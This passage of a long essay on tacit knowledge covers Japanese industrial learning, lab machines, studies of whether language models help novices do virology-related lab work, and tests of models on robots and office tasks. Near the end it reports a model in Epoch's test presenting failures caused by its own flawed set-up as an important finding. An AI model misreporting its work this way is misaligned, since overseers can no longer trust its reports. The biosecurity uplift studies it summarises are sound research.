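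Across 71 Japanese industries, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster between about 1880 and 1910 for each additional standard deviation in an industry's score. The standard error was 3.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 19. Productivity grew 1.2 points a year faster. In the rest of the world as a whole, exports from high-scoring industries grew more slowly than those from other industries.

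The timing also fits. Between 1875 and 1880, when Japan still had few technical books, its high-scoring industries did worse than the rest. The relationship between score and performance turned positive around 1890 and was statistically significant by 1895.

The comparison with Europe is less convincing. Juhász and colleagues report that regions speaking English, French, German or Italian also showed a positive effect. But this is relative to other regions outside Japan, where exports grew 7 points a year more slowly for each standard deviation. The four languages added 7.8 points, which leaves a net gain of less than one point a year, compared with 12 in Japan. Juhász and colleagues suggest that Japan had more to learn because it started late. Something besides books may instead have made Japan different in the 1880s. Compulsory schooling had begun in 1872, so its first pupils were starting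 work. An engineering college founded in 1871 was training students in English, and they could read the original manuals.

Juhász and colleagues conclude that access to technical knowledge was necessary for industrial growth but not sufficient. They cite China as a case where it was not sufficient. China's stock of technical books rose from about 1,000 in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, yet income per person was barely higher in 1961 than in 1950, which they blame on Mao's policies. The evidence that books were necessary is weaker because it depends heavily on one country, but it makes it likely that books helped.

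The British and Japanese experiences are fairly easy to reconcile. British firms wanted to copy particular German processes from reports by people who had only visited the factories. Japanese firms were adopting techniques that had been in use in Britain for decades, and they had manuals written for people setting up and running a plant. Britain had already codified these techniques, so only the Japanese vocabulary for them still had to be created.

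Japan supplemented books with imported instructors, and many large cotton mills ran their own training schools, where the textbooks were mainly translations of catalogues and instructions from the British firm Platt Brothers. In the 1890s, mills with at least one college-educated engineer were more productive than those without one. The Japanese case therefore shows what documents can add when teachers and equipment are available, while the British complaints were about documents that were supposed to be enough on their own.

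### Machines

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method for making many copies of a piece of DNA, is an example of black-boxing. Dennis writes that each laboratory at first depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work. The method later became standardised, and laboratories now buy a machine for it. Staff need to learn to use the machine, but they don't need to have studied with Kary Mullis, who invented the method.

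Accelerators have changed in a similar way. Early cyclotron builders often needed someone trained at Lawrence's Berkeley laboratory, but a company can now buy a synchrotron, a more sophisticated type of accelerator, for industrial uses such as making computer chips.

Much of the skill has moved to the manufacturer, whose engineers have to know how to make a reliable machine. Some of that knowledge is probably unwritten too, but one firm's engineers can now serve thousands of laboratories, none of which needs its own expert. The laboratories come to depend on the manufacturer. After twenty years of buying machines, a laboratory may have nobody left who can do the job by hand, which would be a problem if the firm closed or an experiment needed something the machine could not do.

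Using a machine also creates new tacit knowledge. Piore, who has watched factories install equipment since he was a doctoral student, found that the engineers who had designed or sold a machine usually came to set it up and were its first operators. He had expected to find workers following blueprints. The engineers gradually handed the machine over to workers with less formal education, who came to understand it in their own way and had great trouble explaining what they did. These workers often altered the machine to make it easier to run.

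Piore connects this with a Swedish ironworks at Horndal, where productivity rose by an average of 2 per cent a year for 15 years, or about 35 per cent in total, without new investment. Economists usually cite Horndal as an example of learning by doing, but the figure alone can't show how much of the gain came from skills that the workers could not describe.

A new machine can also interrupt the training of the people who use it. Matthew Beane, whose research Piore summarises, followed trainee surgeons as they progressed from watching operations to assisting and then taking over procedures. Surgical robots disrupted this progression, so a hospital that gains a better tool can also make it harder for the next generation to learn surgery.

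### Theory

A theory explains why something works, so people can use it to decide what to change when they can't copy the original exactly. The TEA laser's short lead is a good example because the physics is simple. When a charged capacitor discharges through a circuit with little resistance, the current at time t is

I = V√(C/L) sin(t/√(LC))

where V is the starting voltage, C the capacitance and L the inductance. The sine reaches its maximum when t/√(LC) equals π/2, so the time to peak current is

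t = (π/2)√(LC)

Suppose the capacitance is 10 nanofarads and the inductance is 100 nanohenries. The current then peaks after about 50 nanoseconds. Ten times the inductance lengthens this by a factor of √10, to about 160 nanoseconds, and reduces the peak current by the same factor, to about a third. A metre of straight wire has an inductance of very roughly 1,000 nanohenries, so a builder could cause this much difference by using a metre of wire instead of ten centimetres. These values are illustrative, not measurements from any of the lasers that Collins studied.

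A builder can learn where to put the capacitor by copying a working laser. A builder who also knows the formula understands that the position matters because of the inductance, and can look for other ways to keep the pulse short, such as using a smaller capacitor, although it would store less energy at the same voltage. Similarly, modern smiths who understand what vanadium does in wootz can use niobium instead.

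But the formula leaves out most of what a laser builder needs to know. It treats the circuit as a capacitor and a coil, whereas the current in a real laser passes through a gas whose resistance changes as it begins to conduct. It gives the time to peak current but not how short that time must be to prevent an arc. It also doesn't help a builder hold a heavy capacitor safely above an electrode or decide whether banister rail will work as the electrode.

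Theory may also need to be taught in person. Feynman diagrams are drawings that physicists use to organise calculations about how particles interact. O'Reagan cites research by the historian David Kaiser, who found that physicists in the early Cold War could rarely learn to use the diagrams from articles alone and needed to learn in person from somebody who had been taught the same way. The diagrams required no hardware or materials, so the difficulty must have been in the method itself.

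Even people who know a theory may not realise that it applies. The formula for a discharging capacitor was in textbooks long before 1970, and the physicists whose lasers failed had presumably learned it as students. They had what Cowan and colleagues call a codebook. But circuit diagrams show a lead as if it had no inductance, so the formula was useful only to someone who already suspected that the lead was the problem.

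## Biological weapons and whether AI advice replaces laboratory skill

Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, scholars who have often worked together, argue that missing hands-on skill and poor organisation held back past biological weapons programmes more than missing information did. They disagree with the many policymakers who have assumed that biological weapons are far cheaper and easier to make than nuclear ones, so that anyone with the right information could produce them. Researchers have recently tested part of the scholars' argument by giving beginners access to language models and recording what they achieved in a laboratory.

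### What held past programmes back

In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Vogel criticised threat assessments that concentrate on technical factors and neglect the social conditions around them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She spent two years in Kazakhstan studying the former Soviet programme, and interviewed people who had worked on the Russian and American ones. She found that the programmes were slow and expensive and rarely achieved what their budgets would suggest, according to *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book.

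Living organisms change and are sensitive to handling, whereas nuclear materials have predictable physical properties. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that biological work depends heavily on experience specific to particular people and places. When the American and Soviet governments moved work to a new site or team, they had long delays and repeated failures. Aum Shinrikyo had similar trouble when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also discusses an eight-page scientific article that raised fears that terrorists might copy its experiment. The team had spent ten years preparing that work and four carrying it out.

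Organisation affects whether people pass such experience on. Soviet staff worked under rigid planning and secrecy, which encouraged them to stick to approved procedures and sometimes to fake results. The American programme suffered from repeated reorganisations and low priority. In an earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued that a programme can gather the relevant information and expertise and still fail.

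As with the nuclear histories, the effect of skill is hard to isolate in these cases because management, money and skill all varied at once. Low priority would have weakened the American programme however skilled its staff were. The Soviet programme was inefficient but still produced hundreds of tons of one agent, so poor organisation did not stop a determined superpower. Only one of the five cases, Aum Shinrikyo, had no state behind it, so there is little evidence about small groups.

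### The case for a lower barrier

PCR machines are one of several products that have reduced the need for manual skill. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA, and since 2012 they have been able to edit genes much more easily. Lynn Eden, who introduced the reviews, asks whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument will still hold after such changes.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls it a fallacy that anyone can use such tools regardless of skill. In a podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, she applies the same argument to AI, saying that new tools create new problems that people need new expertise to solve.

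AutoDNA, an automated laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, offers some support to both sides. Its users describe an experiment in ordinary language, and AI agents plan the work and run the instruments. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026), the science blogger Stephen D. Turner (not the philosopher Stephen Turner) accepts that such a laboratory can reduce the skill its users need, but points out that people built AutoDNA, prepared its supplies and stepped in when equipment failed.

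Scientists at SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, think the phrase "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They argue that some kinds of misuse would require only the basic techniques. As evidence that beginners can learn these, they mention that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. But students usually have teachers, so this is weak evidence of how well somebody would do alone.

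In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments underestimate the danger partly because they assume that tacit knowledge is an obstacle. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They use his case to identify what such a project needs to succeed, and argue that language models can describe these things in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a virology procedure and judged the guidance accurate.

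One successful bomber's case doesn't show how many others tried and failed. He also worked with chemicals rather than the living organisms that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks make biology so difficult. Brent and McKelvey assessed what the models wrote, but not whether a beginner could act on it.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

If unwritten skill is the main obstacle, written advice shouldn't help beginners much. Advice from a language model might help more if the model has learned some of that skill from its training text, or if it can coach people as they work.

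In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had involved at most ten people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 participants from the Boston area. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and all had very little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Neither group was taught laboratory techniques, but participants could attempt each task as often as they liked.

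The trial used the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. OpenAI's GPT-5 was added in August, near the end of the trial. The companies' filters for dangerous requests were switched off.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without them (6.6 per cent), and two more successes would have put the model group ahead. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

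Results for separate tasks were a little more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and significant. The model group also got further through the tasks, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

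The trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit in its main measure, completion of all three tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chance of completing all three is the product of the chances for each. If a beginner had an independent 40 per cent chance at each task, for example, the chance of completing all three would be 6.4 per cent. Advice that raised each chance to 50 per cent would almost double this to 12.5 per cent, but in a group of 76 that would mean only nine or ten successes instead of five. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

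The result seems to support Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, since written advice made little difference to who finished. Participants in both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video can show a technique that is hard to describe. But more than half of the internet group grew cells without a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because biologists traditionally learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. Some unwritten skill is therefore easier to learn alone than the experts had thought.

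The trial had no third group working beside an experienced biologist, so it cannot show how much better the beginners would have done with personal contact.

### Bad advice as well as unskilled hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, casts doubt on the explanation that participants failed because they lacked practical skill. It examined one task that began with choosing materials and a method, which people could do entirely on a computer. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Most of the 56 still failed the task, which seemed to support that explanation.

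The notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 went into their final attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 people succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41 per cent, about twice what the original records implied. Models had often given people the wrong answer to a question whose correct answer was available in writing.

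The trial resembles the early attempts to build lasers from journal articles. When people fail after following wrong written advice, their failure doesn't show that good written advice would have been insufficient. Still, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, and something in the laboratory must have stopped them. The 29 may also have been more capable than the other participants, in which case their 41 per cent success rate is too high an estimate for beginners in general.

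Experts also overestimated the beginners. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the main result before it was known. The median forecast was that 12 per cent would succeed with the internet alone and 27 per cent with AI models. The 17 virologists predicted 30 and 40 per cent, while people chosen for their record of accurate forecasting came much closer to the result. These virologists underestimated how hard their work was to learn, whereas weapons designers had reason to exaggerate the difficulty of theirs. The virologists may have forgotten how much they once had to learn, but there were so few of them that the difference between their forecasts and the others' could be due to chance.

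### Why written tests gave a different answer

The same generation of models did very well on a written test, the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in laboratory work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in a post by one of the trial's senior authors that o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

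Beginners also did much better on written tasks when they had AI models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied 57 people, who could spend up to 13 hours on the longest problems. The models available included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners with models scored 27.7 per cent, compared with 22.2 per cent for experts using only the internet.

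The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a similar effect on planning. Non-experts who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The gap exists partly because experts write the test questions, so they have already decided which details matter and described them in the right vocabulary. A beginner in the laboratory has to notice that something looks wrong and then describe it to the model. Collins's laser builders had the same difficulty with hosts who answered every question but volunteered nothing. In the Active Site trial, 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work.

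Beginners also can't easily recognise a bad answer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored the beginners who were using them, so the beginners missed some of the help available even on tasks that required no laboratory skill. Learning to use a model well may take practice, but in the Active Site trial, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

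In the written study, models may have helped partly by making information easier to find. One exception to their benefit was a long virology problem for which the organisers gave participants the main scientific paper they needed. Participants without models scored 58 per cent and those with models 53 per cent, which is not a meaningful difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to search for sources. This is only weak evidence, because the organisers also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

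Test makers have started to use messier data. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that earlier tests relied on charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may lack the ambiguity of everyday results. Using raw data should make written tests a better guide to laboratory work, but they still don't involve a person carrying out the experiment.

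### Newer models

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025. Since then, OpenAI has moved from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Fable 5 and later versions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and handled badly worded questions better. Newer models would therefore likely help beginners more, but the researchers examined only the models' advice and did not test what a new group of beginners could do with it.

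In its safety report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic considers the model able to give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop biological or chemical weapons, but acknowledges uncertainty. It is more worried about the stronger model behind Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and warned when it launched Fable 5 that the research biology capabilities of such models pose a substantial risk. Fable 5, the version for general use, therefore has safeguards that block high-risk biology. Anthropic's *System Card* for the two versions (9 June 2026) still includes the Virology Capabilities Test, so the company relies partly on the kind of written test that in 2025 had overstated how much models would help beginners.

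The UK institute has also tested novices in the laboratory. It concluded that they can succeed at hard tasks when they have access to models, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But some of Active Site's participants succeeded without models, so this is weak evidence that models help unless novices with models are compared to novices without them. The institute's report does not give detailed results.

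Laboratory trials will probably keep lagging behind the models. According to METR's post, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new leading models came out during the trial. After learning its results, the forecasters expected 7 per cent of people with models to complete the core tasks in a repeat in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. They made those forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure had come from bad advice, so the forecasts may be too low.

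## Whether machine learning captures tacit knowledge

The biology trials measured what beginners could do with a model's advice. They did not settle whether the model had learned skills that the people who wrote its training text never put into words.

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor gave the name Polanyi's paradox to a difficulty that had troubled programmers for decades: "our tacit knowledge of how the world works often exceeds our explicit understanding". To write an ordinary program, a programmer has to know the procedure well enough to set it out as instructions. This is possible for a payroll, because people calculate wages by rules they can state, but not for recognising a chair, which people do easily without knowing how. Autor thought the paradox explained much of the history of computerisation, and that tasks requiring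 adaptability, common sense or creativity were still immensely hard to automate.

Expert systems, popular in the 1970s and 1980s, were the most direct attempt to write tacit knowledge down. Programmers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, had several hundred such rules. The approach could work well in a narrow field whose experts could state most of the knowledge they used. But the interviews were slow, and experts left out whatever they took for granted or did without noticing. Programmers then had to add rules for the exceptions, and someone had to specify when each of those rules applied.

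### Learning from examples

Autor also described the way round the paradox that computer scientists were already trying, which was to build machines that learn from human examples. The potter who can point to the right shade of orange in a kiln but can't describe it shows how this works. Suppose the potter looks at a few thousand photographs of kilns and marks each one "ready" or "not ready". A program represents each photograph as a list of numbers x, such as the amount of red and green in each part of the picture, and calculates a probability that the kiln is ready:

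p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

The numbers in w and b, called weights, start at arbitrary values, so the first answers are useless. For each kiln that the potter called ready, the program records an error of −ln p, and for each of the others −ln(1 − p). A ready kiln that the program rated at 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the total error E, while one it rated at 0.1 adds 2.30. The program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the total,

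w ← w − η ∂E/∂w

where η is a small step size, and it repeats this until the error stops falling. At no point does the potter state a rule or a programmer type one in.

A neural network combines many units of roughly this kind. A language model's network has billions of weights, and for most of its training the "verdict" is the next piece of text that a person wrote.

Machine learning can capture only the tacit knowledge that leaves a trace in the training examples. A program trained on production records from the 1980s could have connected Fogbank's impurity with the good batches only if somebody had measured the impurity, and nobody knew there was a reason to. A program can also learn the wrong clue. If a potter photographed the ready kilns in the evening, a program trained on the photographs could judge whether a kiln was ready by a dark window in the background instead of by the kiln's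 colour.

Autor assumed a little too much when he described such machines as inferring the rules that people tacitly apply. The program only has to match the potter's judgments, and it may do so by a method that the potter's brain does not use.

### The practice of the best support agents

Customer support depends heavily on what Collins calls relational knowledge. An experienced agent could explain to a new colleague how to calm an angry customer or what to ask to find a fault quickly, but seldom has time to write it all down.

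*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant for customer conversations. The agents got the tool at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. An earlier version (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) put the average gain at 14 per cent and the gain for novice and low-skilled workers at 34 per cent.

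In the abstract of that earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Generative AI at Work* (2023), the economists report "suggestive evidence" that the tool spreads the "potentially tacit knowledge" of more able workers. On this reading, the model learned from past conversations what good agents tend to say and suggested it to people who would otherwise have needed months to learn it.

The results fit that reading, since novices had the most to learn from the best agents' methods, which the best agents already knew. But a good searchable manual would also help novices most, so it is impossible to tell from the pattern alone where the useful advice came from. The fall in quality among the best agents suggests that the tool had not captured everything they knew and that following it sometimes made their work worse, though they may just have hurried.

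The assistant's suggestions were easier to use than those of the models in the biology trial, because an agent can send a suggested sentence unchanged, while a beginner in a laboratory has to carry out the suggestion by hand. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also think agents may have learned from the assistant. If so, know-how passed from some people to others through a machine, without anyone writing a manual.

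The tool still relied on agents who had already worked out good answers. When a company releases a product with new faults, somebody has to solve the first few cases before there are any conversations for the tool to learn from.

### Robots

Collins argues that somatic skills are hard to describe because of how human bodies and brains work, so a machine that acquires such a skill does not contradict him. The bicycle-riding robots he discussed could rely on the physics of balance, which engineers already understood. Learning from examples matters more for tasks such as folding a shirt, for which nobody has a convenient formula.

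*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model for controlling robots, which takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Developers usually train such models partly on recordings of robots that people steer by hand. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30 to 100 per cent over the previous model, depending on the type of task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reported that the new model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 per cent of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 per cent, neither of which its predecessor had ever managed. It took down a hanging cup and put it on a table in 75 per cent of attempts, up from 29 per cent.

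In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time. 凤凰网科技 notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or the pace of the line. If the figure refers to single brackets and the errors are independent, the robot would handle twenty in a row without a mistake only about 44 per cent of the time. A practised worker would presumably do much better, but the robot still has manual skills that no one wrote out as rules.

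General-purpose language models can now control robots as well. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave each model a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and two three-fingered hands. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra made no mistakes when playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

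Each model had five practice episodes per task, after which the firm kept only the notes and code that the model had written. The test episodes took place in new rooms with different lighting and layouts, and each began with a copy of those files. Everything the models carried over from practice was therefore in writing, whereas a child who practises riding a bicycle ends up with changed nerves and muscles. A person could read the files, but following them would still require the abilities that the model had before it practised.

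A test on an earlier set of models shows that failure at a manual task need not come from a lack of manual skill. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulation in which a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that it could not lift it. When the testers added an instruction to hold the handles, the model lifted the pot steadily with both hands. It already had the necessary control but lacked a fact that could be stated in one sentence, much like the physicists who did not know about the short lead. All four language models in the test still did worse than a specialised robot controller at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring.

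Robot controllers have improved since then. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot controllers, ranks language models first and second in late November, ahead of every dedicated system. Across five sets of tasks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best controller completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months. Performance on precision tasks showed no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, then improved quickly. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow, but it would be rash to treat the laundry result as a lasting limit.

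### How physicists dismiss a fringe paper

Collective tacit knowledge should be the hardest kind for machine learning to capture, since according to Collins people get it only by taking part in a community. Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that language models lack much of it because scientists pass it on in conversation.

Their main example is a paper that Collins sent to a small group of gravitational-wave physicists. It argued that the standard type of detector, in which light travels through a vacuum, could not detect the waves. The author was a physics professor, and one of the physicists remarked that he knew how to write a scientific paper, but they all decided to ignore it. Collins used their explanations and his own knowledge of the field to list eight reasons. The physicists had never heard of the journal, the author or any similar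 article by him, and he had little record of achievement. The journal and the paper kept citing the same few people. The paper also looked like a typical attack on relativity, a cause they thought was long over, and something about its style was wrong. Collins added that their training had taught them where to direct their attention.

Collins and Thorne consider almost all of these criteria tacit. Physicists absorb them during a long apprenticeship, mostly by talking within small groups whose members trust one another. Language models learn from written text and don't take part in these conversations. New ideas also begin in conversation, with little or nothing written about them at first. The laser's short lead, for example, began as a local habit, then became a topic of conversation, and was only later explained in print in terms of inductance. By the time a model can be trained on text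 about one such discovery, scientists are already discussing newer ones.

The list is awkward evidence for this argument because Collins managed to write it down. A program with access to a library could look up most of the items, including the author's record and the pattern of citations. It is still hard to state how much each item should count. Collins and Thorne make this point about citations, joking that a strict limit might rule out their own paper, which cites Collins many times. Physicists must also leave room for the rare outsider who is right. But Collins and Thorne do not report asking a language model whether the fringe paper was worth reading, which would have been the most direct test of their claim.

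They instead tested a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original puzzle, a game-show host hides a car behind one of three doors and a goat behind each of the others. The contestant picks door A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat. The contestant should now switch to B, because the chance that the car is behind A is still one in three, which leaves two in three for B.

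In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could have seen the car. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right. Collins and Thorne suspect that these versions had picked up the answer from discussions of Fraser's article, or that the company had put it in by hand, and that the models' reasoning had not improved. To test this, Collins and Thorne invented a new version, in which the few survivors of an apocalypse play the game, and put it to 20 models in late April 2025. All 20 recommended switching to B.

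Ten people also gave usable answers. All ten considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with A, which has a two in three chance of hiding one, because switching to B halves that chance. One person wanted to switch to C, where the goat was already visible.

The two groups did not take the same test, which may explain some of the striking contrast between them. Collins and Thorne explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people before asking the question, but gave the models only the question. Anyone who has just heard the answer and is asked the same question with an apocalypse added will guess that the apocalypse must matter. Collins and Thorne also rejected four of the fourteen replies they received, including a bare "yes", which may have been the same answer the models gave. The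 models are also now several generations old.

They expect newer models to solve the apocalypse puzzle once people have discussed it in print. That makes their explanation hard to refute with a published puzzle, since they can always attribute a success to the model's training on published answers. A better test would use a large set of new puzzles that the researchers keep private and give to each new generation of models. If the scores still rose, published answers could not be the reason.

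Another of their examples better fits what is known about learning from examples. The writer Nikhil Anand told GPT-4o that a dead cat had been put in a box with a radioactive isotope, and asked for the chance that it would be alive a day later. The model answered 50 per cent. It gave the familiar answer despite the word "dead" because so much text exists about Schrödinger's cat, which is alive at the start.

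Collins and Thorne accept that a model might find similar criteria for fringe papers in written sources alone, that better designs and training can improve models, and that a model could one day listen to a scientific community's conversations and learn from them. They doubt that haphazard listening would be enough, because human apprentices meet their subject in a structured order. They also see no reason why machines should not contribute in fields where scientists agree so firmly on methods that research becomes puzzle-solving. Given these concessions, their argument is mostly about what models have had access to so far. That access can change, because laboratories already produce recordings of meetings and long message threads that a developer could use if the scientists agreed.

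In the philosopher Stephen Turner's account of habit, people become competent members of a group through feedback and need not have the same thing inside them. If he is right, a neural network that gets enough of the right feedback might behave acceptably without belonging to the group in any deeper sense.

### A house style

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested something close to collective knowledge in its own office. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its everyday work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average, and that staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models did better at clearly defined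 tasks such as coding than at picking up patterns from examples or at tasks that involve judgement.

For one task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and had to design a graphic. It crammed in too much information, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart. In another task, Astra ran a pilot experiment but allowed the models it was studying too little text, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first, just as Bob Harrison knew which differences between his two lasers to ignore.

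In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Again, none of them met the employee standard, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

These results support Collins up to a point. A designer who has worked at Epoch for months has heard colleagues criticise dozens of drafts, and a set of finished graphics does not record what those colleagues rejected or why. But a freelance designer with the same examples and no contact with the staff might have failed too, and Epoch did not test one for comparison. The models saw the examples only as part of the assignment, and nobody adjusted their weights to fit Epoch's style. The test shows what a model can learn from a folder of examples, which may be much less than it could learn from training on years of corrected drafts. Fable 5.1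 became so reliable at making basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

### Copying a trained network

Human skill passes to one learner at a time, and each learner ends up with a somewhat different version of it. Training one weapons designer took about ten years. A trained network is a file of numbers, so anyone with the file, the software that runs it and a suitable computer can make an exact copy in the time it takes to transfer the data. If networks take over a skill, it can survive a generation's retirement as long as someone keeps the file and the means to run it.

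Because a trained network can be copied, someone who steals one gets a system that can already perform the task, whereas the Soviet bomb team still had years of work to do after obtaining stolen papers. The thief does not gain the skill to train the next network, however, just as a laboratory can own a PCR machine without being able to build one.

An exact copy of a network reproduces the original's faults. A hospital with ten doctors has some protection against one doctor's blind spot, but ten copies of one network will tend to miss the same thing. The copy's surroundings also have to match the original's. 新智元 describes a study in which the model had to keep experimenting with how to place its hand when testers withheld the shape of the robot's gripper and how it touches objects. A copy also stays as it was when it was made. A network that had learned how cyclists behave in Amsterdam would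 need new examples after the city's roads or habits changed, whereas the cyclists would adjust without thinking.

### Capturing a skill without explaining it

Training a network achieves only one of the four things Collins means by making knowledge explicit, namely mechanisation. It doesn't produce a longer account that would help a human learner, or explain what causes the skill to work. Every weight is written in the file, but nobody could learn to judge a kiln by reading them.

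If a very small kiln program used only three measurements and gave a large weight to redness, a potter might be able to tell from the weights that redness mattered. A language model has billions of weights that act together, and a single one usually means nothing by itself. Just as the potter cannot describe the right shade of orange, engineers know how they trained the network but do not know in detail how it reaches its answers. The makers of a PCR machine, by contrast, can explain each step it performs.

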